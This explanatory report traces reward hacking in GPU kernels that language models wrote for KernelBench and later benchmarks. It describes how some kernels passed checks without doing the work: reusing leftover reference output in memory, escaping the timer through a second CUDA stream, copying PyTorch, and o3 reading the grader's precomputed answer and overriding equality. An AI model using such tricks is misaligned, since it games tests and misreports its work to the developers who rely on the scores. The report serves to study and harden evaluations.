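# Reward hacking in GPU kernels written by language models

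## How KernelBench tests and times a generated kernel

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU) and performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, or a few operations combined. A neural network is a long chain of such operations, so the speed of its kernels largely determines how much it costs to train and run. In 2025, several groups asked language models to write faster kernels and used a program to score each kernel by checking its output and timing it. Some of the highest-scoring code passed both tests without doing the work any faster, and in some cases without doing it at all. Researchers call this reward hacking. It occurs in many kinds of AI training and testing, but it is unusually easy to study in kernels because anyone with the right GPU can rerun the code and see where the speedup came from.

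Most people who build neural networks never write a kernel. They use PyTorch, a Python library in which adding two lists of numbers takes one line, and PyTorch runs a ready-made kernel to do it. That kernel runs thousands of threads at once, each of which finds its own position in the lists, adds one pair of numbers and stores the sum. Addition leaves little room for optimization, but the running time of larger operations depends heavily on how the code divides the work and moves the data, because a GPU has a little fast memory and a lot of slow memory. Fusion, for example, joins several operations into one kernel so that intermediate results don't have to be written to slow memory and read back.

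Writing such code takes rare expertise and a lot of time. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FlashAttention, a fast kernel for a central step of the Transformer, the architecture behind language models. FlashAttention appeared in 2022, five years after the Transformer, and engineers took two years after the release of Nvidia's Hopper chips to adapt it to them. A blog post from Stanford Scaling Intelligence, the laboratory behind the benchmark, also titled *KernelBench*, cites an estimate that ChatGPT alone used more than half a million kilowatt-hours a day. At that scale, even a 5% speedup saves a substantial amount of money.

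The task also looks ideal for automatic scoring. The slow PyTorch code already exists, so a program can check a generated kernel's output against the original's and time the kernel, without a human judge. The Stanford group was also optimistic because an automatic checker lets a model try repeatedly. In the group's earlier work on software repair, one model's success rate rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. But repeated attempts can also turn up flaws in the checker.

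### The tasks and the score

KernelBench, which a team from Stanford and Princeton published in February 2025, contains 250 tasks in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations that a good programmer would fuse, and Level 3 has 50 complete network architectures, such as AlexNet.

For each task, the model receives a reference implementation in plain PyTorch, and the new kernel must match its output and run faster. The model also receives one worked example and the function that the harness (the code that compiles a kernel, checks its output and times it) uses to generate test inputs. It therefore has the inputs' exact shapes and the method for drawing their values before it writes the kernel. The instructions give it "complete freedom to choose the set of operators" to replace and allow it to leave the others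 unchanged.

The speedup of a kernel is the reference's running time divided by the kernel's. To rank models, Ouyang and colleagues defined fast_p, the share of all tasks for which the kernel is correct and its speedup is greater than p. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks and six of its kernels are correct, with speedups of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.5. Then fast_0, the rate of correct answers, is 60%, fast_1 is 30% and fast_2 is 10%. False kernels distort the score most, in relative terms, at high thresholds, where real successes are few. If one of the four failures were instead an empty program that passed the tests with a speedup of 50, fast_0 would rise from 60% to 70%, but fast_2 would double from 10% to 20%.

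Scores at release were low. DeepSeek R1, then one of the strongest models, beat PyTorch on 12% of Level 1 tasks, 36% of Level 2 and 2% of Level 3 with one attempt per task. When Ouyang and colleagues gave it ten rounds per task, with error messages and timing data after each, those figures rose to 43%, 72% and 18%.

### Four steps and what each one assumes

The harness first compiles the submission, a Python file containing the kernel as a block of CUDA code (CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs). It then runs the file's main function as if it were an ordinary PyTorch operation. This assumes that the compiled kernel performs the computation. Successful compilation doesn't show this, because the main function can call other code instead.

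Next the harness runs the reference and the submission on five sets of random inputs, all of the same shape. To check whether five was enough, Ouyang and colleagues took 100 generated kernels and compared the verdict after 5 inputs with the verdict after 100. Fifty kernels passed every time, 19 gave wrong values every time, and the rest crashed, failed to compile or returned output of the wrong shape. No kernel was right on some inputs and wrong on others. They argued that random testing suits AI kernels because the control flow is fairly simple and the main concern is whether the numbers are correct.

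That experiment is good evidence about accidental mistakes, which tend to spoil every output, but much weaker evidence about kernels that work only on the kind of input the test uses. In some tasks, the correct output also barely depends on the input. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of mean(softmax(x)). Softmax turns a list of n numbers into n positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n, and a kernel that ignores its input and returns that constant will pass. The same paper estimated that KernelBench overstated the rate of correct kernels by 31%. Part of that gap may come from tensor shapes that KernelBench left out on purpose, since its makers wanted specialized kernels and promised correctness only for the given shapes. *RESOLVE* (2026), which presents a method for validating kernels, also casts doubt on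 the claim about simple control flow. It argues that uniform random data can miss branches in the code and corner cases of rounding, so its method uses ten families of input distributions.

In the third step, the harness compares the kernel's output with the reference output. Two correct programs seldom agree to the last digit, because computers round, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. The harness therefore needs a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as correct. The paper gives no figure, but the Stanford Scaling Intelligence post puts both the absolute and the relative tolerance at 0.01, which it describes as "generous", to leave room for lower precision and alternative algorithms. Under PyTorch's usual rule, which adds the two allowances, any output from 4.94 to 5.06 passes when the reference value is 5. The check is reliable only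 if outputs are large compared with 0.01, because a kernel that returns only zeros passes when every correct value is between -0.01 and 0.01.

The harness times the code last. After three warm-up runs, it runs the code 100 times and takes the mean. It measures each run with CUDA events, which are markers placed before and after the work. The GPU records the time when it reaches each marker. Ouyang and colleagues found that the runs varied by less than 3%, so the measurement is precise. But it may not measure the right thing, because the method assumes that all of the kernel's work falls between the two markers. It also assumes that the PyTorch reference is a fair baseline.

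The paper reports no cheating. Its analysis of failures covers compile errors, crashes, wrong shapes and wrong values, and the fast outliers it examines have ordinary explanations. In the most striking case, the task was to multiply a diagonal matrix (zero everywhere except on the diagonal) by a full one. The reference builds the whole diagonal matrix, zeros included, and performs a full multiplication. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's kernel multiplied each row of the second matrix by the matching diagonal entry, which gives the same answer about 13 times faster.

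### Reward hacking and its four common patterns

Reward hacking means getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring, without doing what the score was meant to measure. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), a later kernel benchmark, defines it in nearly the same way, as exploiting loopholes in the evaluation without genuinely solving the task. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

Later in 2025 the Stanford group released a revised benchmark, and the accompanying post, Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, lists four patterns that had become common:

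- The submission contains no CUDA kernel and calls ready-made operations from PyTorch or from cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library.
- The submission contains a real kernel but never calls it, and a library operation or a simpler version does the work.
- The kernel is empty, and the harness finds the right answer anyway because it reads the output from memory where the reference has just left its own.
- The timer stops too early, either because the code lacks proper synchronization (making the program wait until queued GPU work has finished) or because the work runs in a different CUDA stream, or queue of GPU work, from the one under the timer.

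Some of these are worse than others. A submission that calls cuBLAS computes the right answer, and its measured running time may be accurate. The claim that the model wrote a kernel is false, though even that is arguable when the prompt lets the model leave operators unchanged. An empty kernel is useless, and if a kernel does work that the timer misses, its speedup appears only in the benchmark's results.

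### Checking a speedup against the hardware

You can detect some false results without reading any code. A GPU's peak rates of arithmetic and data movement set a hardware limit, which engineers call the "speed of light": the shortest time in which that GPU could do the required work. Stanford Scaling Intelligence works through the example of multiplying two 4096×4096 matrices on an Nvidia H100 in BF16, a format that takes two bytes per number.

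Each of the 4096² entries in the result needs 4096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion operations. The H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion of them a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 ms. The GPU must also read two matrices and write one, which moves 3 × 4096² × 2 bytes, or about 96 MB. At 3.35 terabytes a second, this takes at least 0.029 ms. The GPU can compute and move data at the same time, so the minimum time is the larger of the two figures, 0.138 ms. If a harness reports 0.05 ms for this multiplication, that time is wrong, even if the kernel passed every correctness test.

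The estimate assumes perfect use of the chip and no time spent starting the kernel. Real kernels are slower, so a time very close to the limit should also be checked. A time above the limit doesn't show that a kernel is legitimate. If a legitimate kernel needs 0.3 ms, one that cheats could report 0.2 ms and still be above the limit. The limit must also be based on the work the task requires, which may be less than the reference does. In the diagonal-matrix task, a limit based on the full multiplication could have led to a legitimate kernel being rejected.

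### What version 0.1 repaired

The largest change in v0.1 was to problem sizes. Dozens of Level 1 and Level 2 tasks had finished in microseconds on an H100, so launch overhead, the fixed time needed to start a kernel, could exceed the time spent on the computation. The Stanford group resized the tasks to take between 1 and 15 ms. The ReLU task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, went from 0.013 ms to 6.97 ms. An overhead of 0.01 ms, for example, would be most of the original time but only about 0.1% of the new one.

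The group also repaired tasks whose output carried little information. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had earlier filtered out more than forty such tasks. One Level 2 sequence averaged everything down to a single value and then applied softmax, which always gives 1 for a single value, so a kernel that just returns 1 is correct but useless. Some Level 3 networks stored internal state between calls, and the new versions take that state as input and return it as output.

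The group added an optional function that draws more varied inputs from several distributions, some strictly positive and some prone to extreme values. The default is still the standard normal distribution. Inspect Evals' *KernelBench*, a widely available adaptation of v0.1, still defaults to five inputs and 100 timed runs, although it checks the submitted code for invalid kernels before scoring. Stricter tests appeared in 2026, including those in *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

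Stanford Scaling Intelligence did not claim that v0.1 solved reward hacking. When the group patched known exploits, new ones appeared that were often harder to detect, and it advised users to inspect any high-scoring output by hand. According to the project's README, reproduced on ecosyste.ms' *KernelBench* page, the team does not "review, validate, or endorse" kernels or reported speedups and leaves that job to whoever publishes a result.

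## METR's kernel study and Sakana AI's corrected speedups

In February 2025, the month KernelBench came out, METR and the Japanese startup Sakana AI each published results from systems that searched for fast kernels on its tasks. Both systems produced kernels that passed the correctness test by reading an answer already in memory. METR noticed one such result and removed it before publishing. Six days after METR published, Sakana AI announced speedups of 10 to 100 times, and had to apologize after an outside tester examined its kernels.

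### METR's KernelAgent

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, published on 14 February, studies what models can do rather than cheating. METR wanted early evidence on how far AI systems could automate AI research, where writing fast kernels is one bottleneck. METR argued that KernelBench's first results had captured only a small fraction of the models' abilities, because the benchmark's makers had spent less than a dollar per task and given the models little supporting software.

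METR's system, KernelAgent, runs eight attempts at a task in parallel. Whenever an attempt finishes, KernelAgent uses speedup to choose a new starting point from among the reference code and the finished attempts, then asks the model to improve on it. Most models got 300 attempts per task, while the more expensive o1 got 40. The models also received documentation for CUDA and for Triton, a Python-based language for writing kernels.

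For each task, METR kept the fastest correct kernel, or the reference if nothing beat it, so no speedup could fall below 1. It then took the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of all n speedups. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high reasoning setting, averaged 1.81x. Taking the best kernel from any model on each task gave 2.01x, compared with 1.05x for the kernels from the original benchmark.

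A geometric mean limits the effect of a single false result. METR's final set had 219 tasks: 205 from KernelBench and 14 new ones based on recent models such as DeepSeek-V3. Changing one task's speedup from 1 to a false 1,000 would raise the geometric mean by about 3%, but would add more than 4.5 to an ordinary average. But a search like KernelAgent's can turn one false result into many, because a kernel that appears very fast is a likely starting point for later attempts.

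METR estimated that optimizing a model with o3-mini would pay for itself after about 27 hours of computing on an H100. It did not conclude that AI could replace kernel engineers. The reference implementations are plain PyTorch, which is easier to beat than optimized code, and the agents failed when METR asked them to adapt FlashAttention 2 to new constraints.

### What METR removed

METR dropped 45 of the 250 tasks in Levels 1 to 3. It dropped tasks whose outputs lay between -0.01 and 0.01, where rounding errors can be large relative to the answer. It also dropped tasks whose output hardly changed with the random seed, because a kernel could store one answer and reuse it. It removed tasks whose output was nearly uniform along one dimension because that uniformity made them unrealistically easy. Some tasks only needed more varied model weights, so METR repaired and kept them.

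These faults are easy to miss when reading a task. METR gives the example of relu(x - 2). If x comes from a standard normal distribution, x - 2 is negative about 98% of the time, and ReLU turns those values into zeros. Averages over large inputs cause a similar problem. The mean of a million standard normal values typically differs from zero by about 0.001, so a kernel that always returns zero will pass.

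METR then removed 17 solutions that used CUDA streams, because it couldn't time work in several streams reliably unless the solution synchronized them. Some of the 17 may have been good kernels. Finally, METR inspected solutions by hand and found one that was far too fast. It believed the cause was torch.empty, a PyTorch function that had given the new kernel the same memory the reference had used.

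After these removals, the largest speedup on any task was 30x, and only 5.4% of tasks reached 6.5x. METR warned that some of the remaining tasks probably still had flaws it had not noticed.

### How a kernel can return an answer it never computed

The function torch.empty reserves memory for a result without writing anything into it. Programmers use it because clearing memory takes time and a correct kernel will overwrite every value anyway. One of METR's published examples, an o1 kernel with a speedup of 2.19x, uses it in this ordinary way.

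PyTorch also recycles memory. When a program no longer needs a block of GPU memory, PyTorch keeps the block, old contents included, and gives it to a later request of a suitable size. In a harness that saves a separate copy of the reference output, these two features can defeat the correctness test:

1. The harness runs the reference, which writes the correct answer into a block of GPU memory.
2. The harness saves its copy, and PyTorch frees the original block without erasing it.
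3. The new submission calls torch.empty for an output of the same shape, and PyTorch returns the block that still contains the answer.
4. The new kernel runs but writes nothing.
5. The harness compares the untouched block with its copy, finds no difference and marks the kernel correct.

Random inputs don't help, because the reference runs again on each new input and leaves a new correct answer in memory. An empty kernel can therefore still pass, and so can one that computes a tenth of the output and leaves the rest unwritten. Outside the harness, the unwritten part contains whatever was already in memory. A harness can prevent these false passes by overwriting the freed memory with junk values before it runs the new kernel.

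A model can produce such a kernel by accident. For example, a mistake in the number of threads can leave most of the output unwritten. A test would normally catch this, but here the harness reports a correct answer and a very short runtime, so a search program will build on that kernel.

### Sakana AI's evolutionary search

Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February. Lange, Prasad and colleagues describe the system in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (2025). A language model first rewrites the PyTorch code as a plain function, then translates the function into CUDA, using error messages to guide repeated attempts. The system then evolves the working kernel over ten generations of four kernels each.

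To produce a new generation, the system gives several models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, along with data on how they ran. Some prompts call for a "crossover" that combines the strengths of different kernels. The system also stores successful kernels in an archive and uses them as examples for other tasks. Model fees for the whole process were about $15 per kernel.

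This design reuses the kernels that the harness accepts. If an incorrect kernel passes the test and looks very fast, it goes to the end of the list, where the prompt presents it as the best example so far. It can also enter the archive and influence kernels for other tasks.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes Sakana's original claim that its kernels ran as much as 10 to 100 times faster than native and compiled PyTorch. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reported a speedup of about 57x for multiplication by a diagonal matrix and a claimed speedup of up to 5x over existing CUDA kernels.

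The claim of 10 to 100 times speedups depended entirely on extreme results. The median speedup in the paper was 1.34x across all 250 tasks, and 1.52x across the 186 tasks on which the system matched or beat PyTorch. A few extreme values barely move a median, so a small number of false kernels would have had little effect on these figures.

### The exposure and the correction

Sakana released about 30,000 kernels with the paper and described more than 17,000 of them as verified, which allowed outsiders to test them. Lange and colleagues credit a Twitter user, @main_horse, with helping to show that the system had found a way to cheat. It had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code. Halfacree described the exploit as reusing results from an earlier PyTorch run, which matches the mechanism METR had published days before.

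Sakana gave two accounts of how serious the exploit was. In the paper's limitations section, Lange and colleagues write that it let the system avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases" and that they strengthened the harness "to eliminate such loopholes". In a public statement that Halfacree added to the article on 24 February, the company changed the frequency to "in a number of cases". It also admitted that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks, and claimed only to have eliminated "many of such loopholes". The company apologized and promised a revised paper.

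Neither version gives a count. The public statement is the broader admission and probably the later one, since Halfacree's original article already mentioned some discarded results and the paper still has its original date. If so, Sakana first estimated "a small percentage" and soon replaced that with vaguer wording.

The company's chief executive, David Ha, later said preliminary results put the gain "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report. That corresponds to speedups of 1.1x to 2x, which fits the paper's medians.

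Sakana doesn't appear to have formally retracted anything. The paper remains available, and its abstract still reports improvements of at least 50x on some operations. Sakana's project page now contains the abstract of a successor paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, but no notice of a correction.

The memory flaw was only part of the problem. In the February paper, Lange and colleagues cite METR's study and acknowledge that they did not filter the tasks as METR had. They kept KernelBench unchanged to make comparison easier, and instead checked their top kernels for trivial code and for accuracy on a range of inputs. A kernel that exploits a badly designed task can pass the accuracy check because its answer is correct.

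### What happened when Sakana excluded flawed tasks

In the successor paper, from September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark called robust-kbench. To show why it was needed, they first ran an updated version of their search on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's Levels 1 and 2. The average speedup was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated.

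They used newer models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so this isn't a retest of the February kernels. But it casts doubt on the February paper's best results. Of the eight kernels that paper highlighted from Levels 1 and 2, six were for tasks that the same group now excluded, including all four with speedups above 10x.

Lange and colleagues' exclusions went well beyond METR's. They applied similar numerical tests, but they also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to identify references that were inefficient or did redundant work. Their tables list 88 of the 200 tasks, including about 60 that passed every numerical test and were flagged only by Claude. Excluding the tasks that the group no longer trusted cut the speedup by about half, from 3.13x to 1.49x. Cheating may not account for the whole drop, because some kernels for the tasks flagged only by Claude may have beaten a slow reference fairly.

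### Is a valid shortcut cheating?

Lange and colleagues print the code of two kernels they call "cheating". One multiplies a diagonal matrix by a full matrix 51 times faster than PyTorch. It multiplies each row of the full matrix by one number instead of performing a full matrix multiplication. For two 4096×4096 matrices, that takes about 17 million operations instead of 137 billion. Ouyang and colleagues had presented the same shortcut as a striking success in the KernelBench paper.

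The shortcut gives the right answer for any diagonal matrix, and finding a way to compute the same result with less computation is part of a kernel engineer's job. The printed code has a bug: if the matrix width isn't a multiple of 128, some threads write zeros into the next row. The benchmark never tests such a width, but the speedup doesn't depend on the bug. Lange and colleagues attribute the contamination to the inefficient reference.

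The other kernel is harder to defend. Its task applies a 3D transposed convolution (a compute-heavy operation that combines neighboring values), averages the result over all channels, adds a constant, and then applies softmax, tanh and a scaling factor. The averaging leaves one channel, so softmax receives a single number and always returns 1. Whatever the input, the final output is tanh(1), or about 0.76, times the scaling factor. The kernel writes that value and runs 124 times faster than the reference.

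A comment in the code correctly explains why the output is constant. The code also contains the loops for the full convolution but never uses their result. A compiler can delete such unused code, which probably explains why the kernel runs so fast.

You can distinguish these kernels from the one METR removed by running them in a fresh program, without the reference. The diagonal-matrix and softmax kernels still return correct answers on the benchmark's inputs, but a kernel that relies on leftover memory returns garbage. In that sense, both of Lange and colleagues' examples are valid, and the problem is mainly with the tasks.

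The February results support this view. The prompts used during translation didn't ask for speed, yet Lange and colleagues report that the best kernels at that stage were already 40 times faster than PyTorch on the diagonal-matrix task, 59 times faster on the softmax task, and 112 times faster on a third task. The third task normalizes groups of values so that each group has a mean of zero, then takes the mean of all the values. With PyTorch's default settings, the answer is zero for every input.

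There is still good reason to reject the softmax result, because the task was meant to measure how well a model can speed up a convolution and the operations after it, and returning a constant doesn't demonstrate that skill. The kernel therefore counts as reward hacking, even though its answer is correct. The diagonal-matrix kernel is much closer to ordinary optimization. METR avoids most of this argument by removing the task before testing, so nobody has to decide whether a correct shortcut is cheating.

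### What robust-kbench changed

In robust-kbench, Lange and colleagues replaced these tasks with operations that people use in practice, such as layer normalization and parts of ResNet and Llama models. The benchmark tests each kernel with several sets of starting values and input settings, which makes it harder for a kernel to pass if it works in only one case. It also covers the backward pass, which computes how to adjust a network's weights during training. In their own search for kernels, the group rejected any whose output differed from the reference by more than 0.00001, a limit 1,000 times tighter than KernelBench's 0.01.

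On these tasks, the best forward-pass speedups were about 2.5x, and backward-pass speedups were smaller. Lange and colleagues also tested the optimized kernels on input shapes that the search had not used. The ResNet kernel kept its speedup, but kernels for layer normalization and for a small digit-recognition network lost some of theirs. Those kernels were correct, but the search had fitted them too closely to the sizes it timed.

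The group also added language models that read each kernel and predict whether it will fail to compile, access memory wrongly or give inaccurate numbers. The models' accuracy ranged from 73% for numerical errors to 82% for compilation errors. In forward-pass tests, this screening raised the share of working kernels from 55–70% to 80–85%. It saves GPU time but doesn't replace running the code, especially for catching numerical errors.

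### A later review of Sakana's archive

A year after the announcement, Hari, Balaji and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) compared Sakana's original kernels with their own system's in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*. They chose 59 KernelBench tasks that matter for modern language models. For each task, a language model reviewed the archived kernels that Sakana had marked correct, starting with the fastest, until it found one that it judged neither gamed the benchmark nor only called PyTorch operations.

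The archive had no correct kernel for two tasks. The reviewer accepted a kernel for 52 others, although 24 of those kernels had minor issues, such as a small mathematical approximation. It rejected every candidate for the remaining five tasks, in three cases because the code only called PyTorch and in two because of gaming.

The reviewer went through 450 kernels to reach these verdicts, so it rejected nearly 400. The archive has about 70 supposedly correct kernels per task on average, so the five tasks with no acceptable kernel could account for some 350 of the rejections, and the other 52 tasks might have needed only about one each. The high total therefore doesn't show that most of Sakana's fastest kernels were false.

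The 52 accepted kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 1.13x. This isn't directly comparable with METR's 1.81x, because METR replaced every slow kernel with the reference and Hari and colleagues did not. They also relied on Sakana's reported times instead of rerunning the kernels. A reviewer that only reads code can recognize a constant output or a call to PyTorch, but it could easily miss a small indexing mistake that leaves the output unwritten.

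## Kernels from reinforcement learning, and o3's kernel that returned the grader's answer

METR's and Sakana AI's systems reused their fastest kernels as starting points but didn't change the language models that wrote them. Reinforcement learning does change the model. The model writes many kernels, a harness scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write kernels like the high-scoring ones. If a false kernel scores well, the model learns to write more like it. Two groups that trained models on KernelBench tasks reported this problem in July 2025.

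### Why training can reinforce a copy of the reference

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write CUDA kernels over several rounds of feedback. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored 0.3 plus its speedup over PyTorch, so one that matched PyTorch's speed scored 1.3.

Their early experiments used a small model with 7 billion parameters, which often ran the PyTorch reference instead of a kernel. Sometimes it copied the reference code. Sometimes it put a broken CUDA kernel inside a try-except statement, so that the program fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed. In other cases, it wrote a class containing CUDA code, then defined a second class with the same name that inherited everything from the reference. Python uses the later definition, so the CUDA code never ran.

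A copy of the reference is no faster than the reference, so it may seem odd that training would favor it. Baronio and colleagues explain that when a model can't write a working kernel, the copies are probably the only attempts that earn any reward. Their training method then exaggerates the difference. It compares 16 attempts at the same task and gives each one an "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

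advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 15 attempts fail and one copies PyTorch, the mean reward is about 0.08 and the standard deviation about 0.31, so the copy gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure gets -0.26. A real kernel with a speedup of 10 would also get 3.87 if it were the only success, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the reward's size. If eight attempts are real kernels with a speedup of 2, one is a copy and seven fail, the copy's advantage drops to about 0.06, and training barely reinforces it.

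A more capable starting model therefore helps. Baronio and colleagues switched to QwQ-32B, which could write some working kernels from the start. But the incentive to copy remained, because a real kernel that runs at half of PyTorch's speed scores 0.8, while a copy scores 1.3. The group therefore also gave zero reward to any submission that used PyTorch's neural-network operations or contained "try", "except", or "pass", the Python keyword for an empty block. These rules can reject legitimate kernels, which may contain a try statement, but losing a few good kernels in training does less harm than reinforcing a bad habit.

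QwQ-32B still used a partial version of the same trick. On Level 2 tasks, which reward fusion, it fused trivial operations such as ReLU and left the compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch. Such a submission contains a kernel that does real work, and KernelBench's original instructions would have allowed it. Kevin's instructions were to replace the PyTorch operators with CUDA, so Baronio and colleagues extended the zero-reward rule to all of PyTorch's functional operators.

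They also found the leftover-memory flaw in KernelBench's harness and fixed it by running the new kernel before the reference. When they tried giving partial credit for code that compiled, the model began to produce code that compiled but didn't necessarily work.

Under the final rules, training raised the share of 100 test tasks with at least one correct kernel from 56% to 82%. The mean speedup rose from 0.53x to 1.10x, taking the best result for each task and counting failures as zero.

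### Kernels that run but contribute nothing

A rule that every submission must contain a working kernel is easy to satisfy without optimizing anything. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, used reinforcement learning to improve GPT-5's Triton code and found six types of hack. Several were familiar, such as calling the PyTorch operation directly or defining a kernel and never using it. Two others launched a kernel that made no difference:

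- An identity kernel copies its input unchanged. PyTorch performs the whole computation, and the kernel copies the result.
- A no-op kernel performs arithmetic that has no effect, such as adding zeros or multiplying by ones.

Both add work, so they should make the program slightly slower, but they can still earn reward in training. Tehrani and colleagues use a reward from 0 to 1 and give roughly 0.5 to a correct submission that is about as fast as their baseline, PyTorch's own compiler.

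The group used two checks. The first, static reachability analysis, examines the code without running it. It finds every kernel definition, starts at the class the harness will call, and follows each name there to its definition, then each name in that definition, and so on. If this search never reaches a kernel, the submission gets zero. That catches code that only calls PyTorch or never refers to the kernels it defines, but an identity kernel passes because the program does use it. A kernel in a branch that never executes also passes, because its name still appears in the code.

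To catch these cases, the second check is meant to have GPT-5 read the submission along with a list of known hacks. GPT-5 can also flag types of hack that aren't on the list. The check depends on GPT-5 recognizing tricks written by a fine-tuned version of itself.

### How work in a second stream escapes the timer

The largest false speedups came from the timing test. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, on KernelBench. In the last stage of training, they gave the model earlier kernels with their speedups to compare and had it write a new kernel intended to be faster. A kernel with a false speedup could therefore earn a reward and also be reused as an example, as in Sakana AI's search.

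KernelBench's timer put its start and end markers in the main CUDA stream. The trained model learned to avoid it as follows:

1. The harness places the start marker in the main stream and calls the submission.
2. The submission puts its work in a second stream and returns without waiting for it to finish.
3. The main stream has nothing left to do, so the GPU reaches the end marker almost immediately and the timer stops.
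4. The second stream finishes the computation.

The correctness test doesn't catch this because the harness waits for all GPU work to finish before it compares the outputs. A computation that takes 5 ms but keeps the main stream busy for only 0.05 ms appears 100 times faster than it is.

Using several streams is a normal way to run independent operations at the same time, and a programmer can forget to make one stream wait for another. But the omission is a bug as well as a timing error, because in a real program the next operation in the main stream could read the output before the second stream has finished writing it.

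Of the 250 kernels in Li and colleagues' first implementation, 82 (32.8%) used this loophole, producing a false overall speedup of 18x. The fix is to make the main stream wait for every other stream before the GPU reaches the end marker. Li and colleagues concluded that changing the prompt would not have been enough.

The false figure was probably the one they first published. The original abstract gave an average speedup of 17.7x and a maximum of 449x. On the Hugging Face page for *CUDA-L1*, a user reported that several people had tested the kernels independently and found missing synchronization, weak baselines and submissions that only called PyTorch. The user tested five random problems and found speedups below 1.5x after correcting the benchmark and removing PyTorch features that would have sped up the reference too. The team replied that it had fixed the timing and added stronger baselines.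 The revised results show an average speedup of 3.12x, a median of 1.42x and a maximum of 120x.

Li and colleagues describe three other hacks:

- The submission returns a special object that stores the inputs and postpones the computation until the correctness test asks for the values. The timer measures only the creation of the object. Users on GitHub discovered this one.
- The submission reduces settings such as the batch size, so there is less work to do.
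- The submission saves an old result and returns it when a new input occupies the same memory address. The answer is usually wrong, but it sometimes falls within the tolerance.

The new harness prevents postponed computation by requiring an ordinary PyTorch tensor with memory already allocated. To catch unanticipated hacks, the group added a second model, DeepSeek-R1, which inspects the code whenever the reward jumps and is also shown the three most similar cases from a database of known hacks. DeepReinforce's blog post *CUDA-L1* (2025) puts the checker's accuracy at just over 60%, so the checker is far from a complete defense.

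The group also limited how much one result could affect training by measuring each reward in standard deviations from the mean and capping it at 1.5. A false speedup of 100x then counts no more than any real one that reaches the cap, but the model is still rewarded for it.

Even the corrected average includes results that other groups would exclude. One of DeepReinforce's showcase results is a 64x speedup on the diagonal-matrix task. The solution uses the same mathematical shortcut as the earlier systems and is a single line of PyTorch with no CUDA kernel, so it would have scored zero under Kevin's rules. The 120x result comes from code that checks whether one setting is zero and skips the entire computation if so. Neither speedup depends on a timing error, but both make the average a poor measure of how well the model writes kernels.

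### o3 and the prefix-sum kernel

These training results don't show whether a model recognizes that it is cheating. A small model that copies PyTorch may only have learned that such code scores well. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, has more direct evidence from OpenAI's o3.

METR asked o3 to write a fast Triton kernel for a prefix sum, which replaces each number in a list with the total up to that point, so that 3, 1, 4 becomes 3, 4, 8. The grader had already computed the correct answer when it called o3's function. In Python, a function can inspect the variables of the function that called it. o3's code found the grader's answer this way and returned it. The code also disabled synchronization, which kept the grader from measuring the real running time, and the submission appeared to be almost infinitely fast.

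A kernel can exploit leftover memory by accident, but o3 is very unlikely to have written a search for the grader's answer by mistake. In the code's comments, o3 described the function as a solution "for the Kaggle scorer" and labeled the branch that returned the answer a "shortcut path". According to the comments, the function would run a real kernel if it found no precomputed answer, so a user who tried it outside the grader might see nothing wrong.

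In another example, o3 returned an object with a single element and changed how PyTorch tests for equality, so that any comparison with the correct answer would succeed. The CUDA-L1 submission that postponed its computation also returned a special object in place of a result, but that object eventually computed the answer.

### How often o3 cheated

METR measured how often an earlier version of o3 tried to cheat on two collections of tasks, most of which are not about kernels. The model tried to cheat in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Attempts were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, the model eventually tried to cheat in every run.

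METR suggests several reasons for the gap. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the entire scoring function, which made the function easier to bypass and may have drawn o3's attention to that option. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and they used different supporting software. The difficulty explanation resembles Baronio and colleagues' account of Kevin, in which hacks become dominant when the model can't solve the task honestly.

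Differences in detection may also have contributed. On RE-Bench, METR looked for suspiciously high scores, then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. HCAST scores can't exceed 1, so a high score is weak evidence of cheating. For those tasks, METR used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to select runs for human review. When METR compared the two methods on runs by another model, each missed cases that the other found. METR warned that its totals could be significant underestimates.

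### Did o3 know it was cheating?

After o3 produced the prefix-sum plan, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. This rules out the explanation that o3 misunderstood the task and thought the user would be happy with a copied answer.

The question came after the plan, so the answers alone don't prove that o3 was considering the user's intention when it wrote the code. The comments, which o3 wrote as part of the solution, are better evidence. They show that the code treated the grader as a special case, though they don't mention the user's wishes. Together, the comments and the answers make it very likely that o3 had the information it needed to recognize the cheating and produced the code anyway.

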